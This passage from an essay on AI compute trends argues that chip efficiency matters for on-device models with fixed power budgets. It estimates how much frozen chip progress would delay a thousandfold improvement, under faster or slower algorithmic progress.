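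These limits weaken the case that transistor physics will determine how far AI gets, but chip progress still matters. When money, power and factory output stop growing, better chips are one of the few ways left to get more computing from them.

### Models that have to fit in a device

Efficiency matters more for a model that has to run on a phone, a robot or a private car, because the device's power budget is fixed. Useful computing in such a device can grow only through better chips and better algorithms, as in the scenario where spending freezes.

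If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, freezing chip progress would delay a thousandfold improvement from 4.3 years to 5.5. But small models may benefit less from new algorithms. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han found in small training runs, the wait would grow from 7 years to almost 11. Both estimates assume that savings in training carry over to running the finished model, which they may not. Distillation from larger models could shorten the wait.
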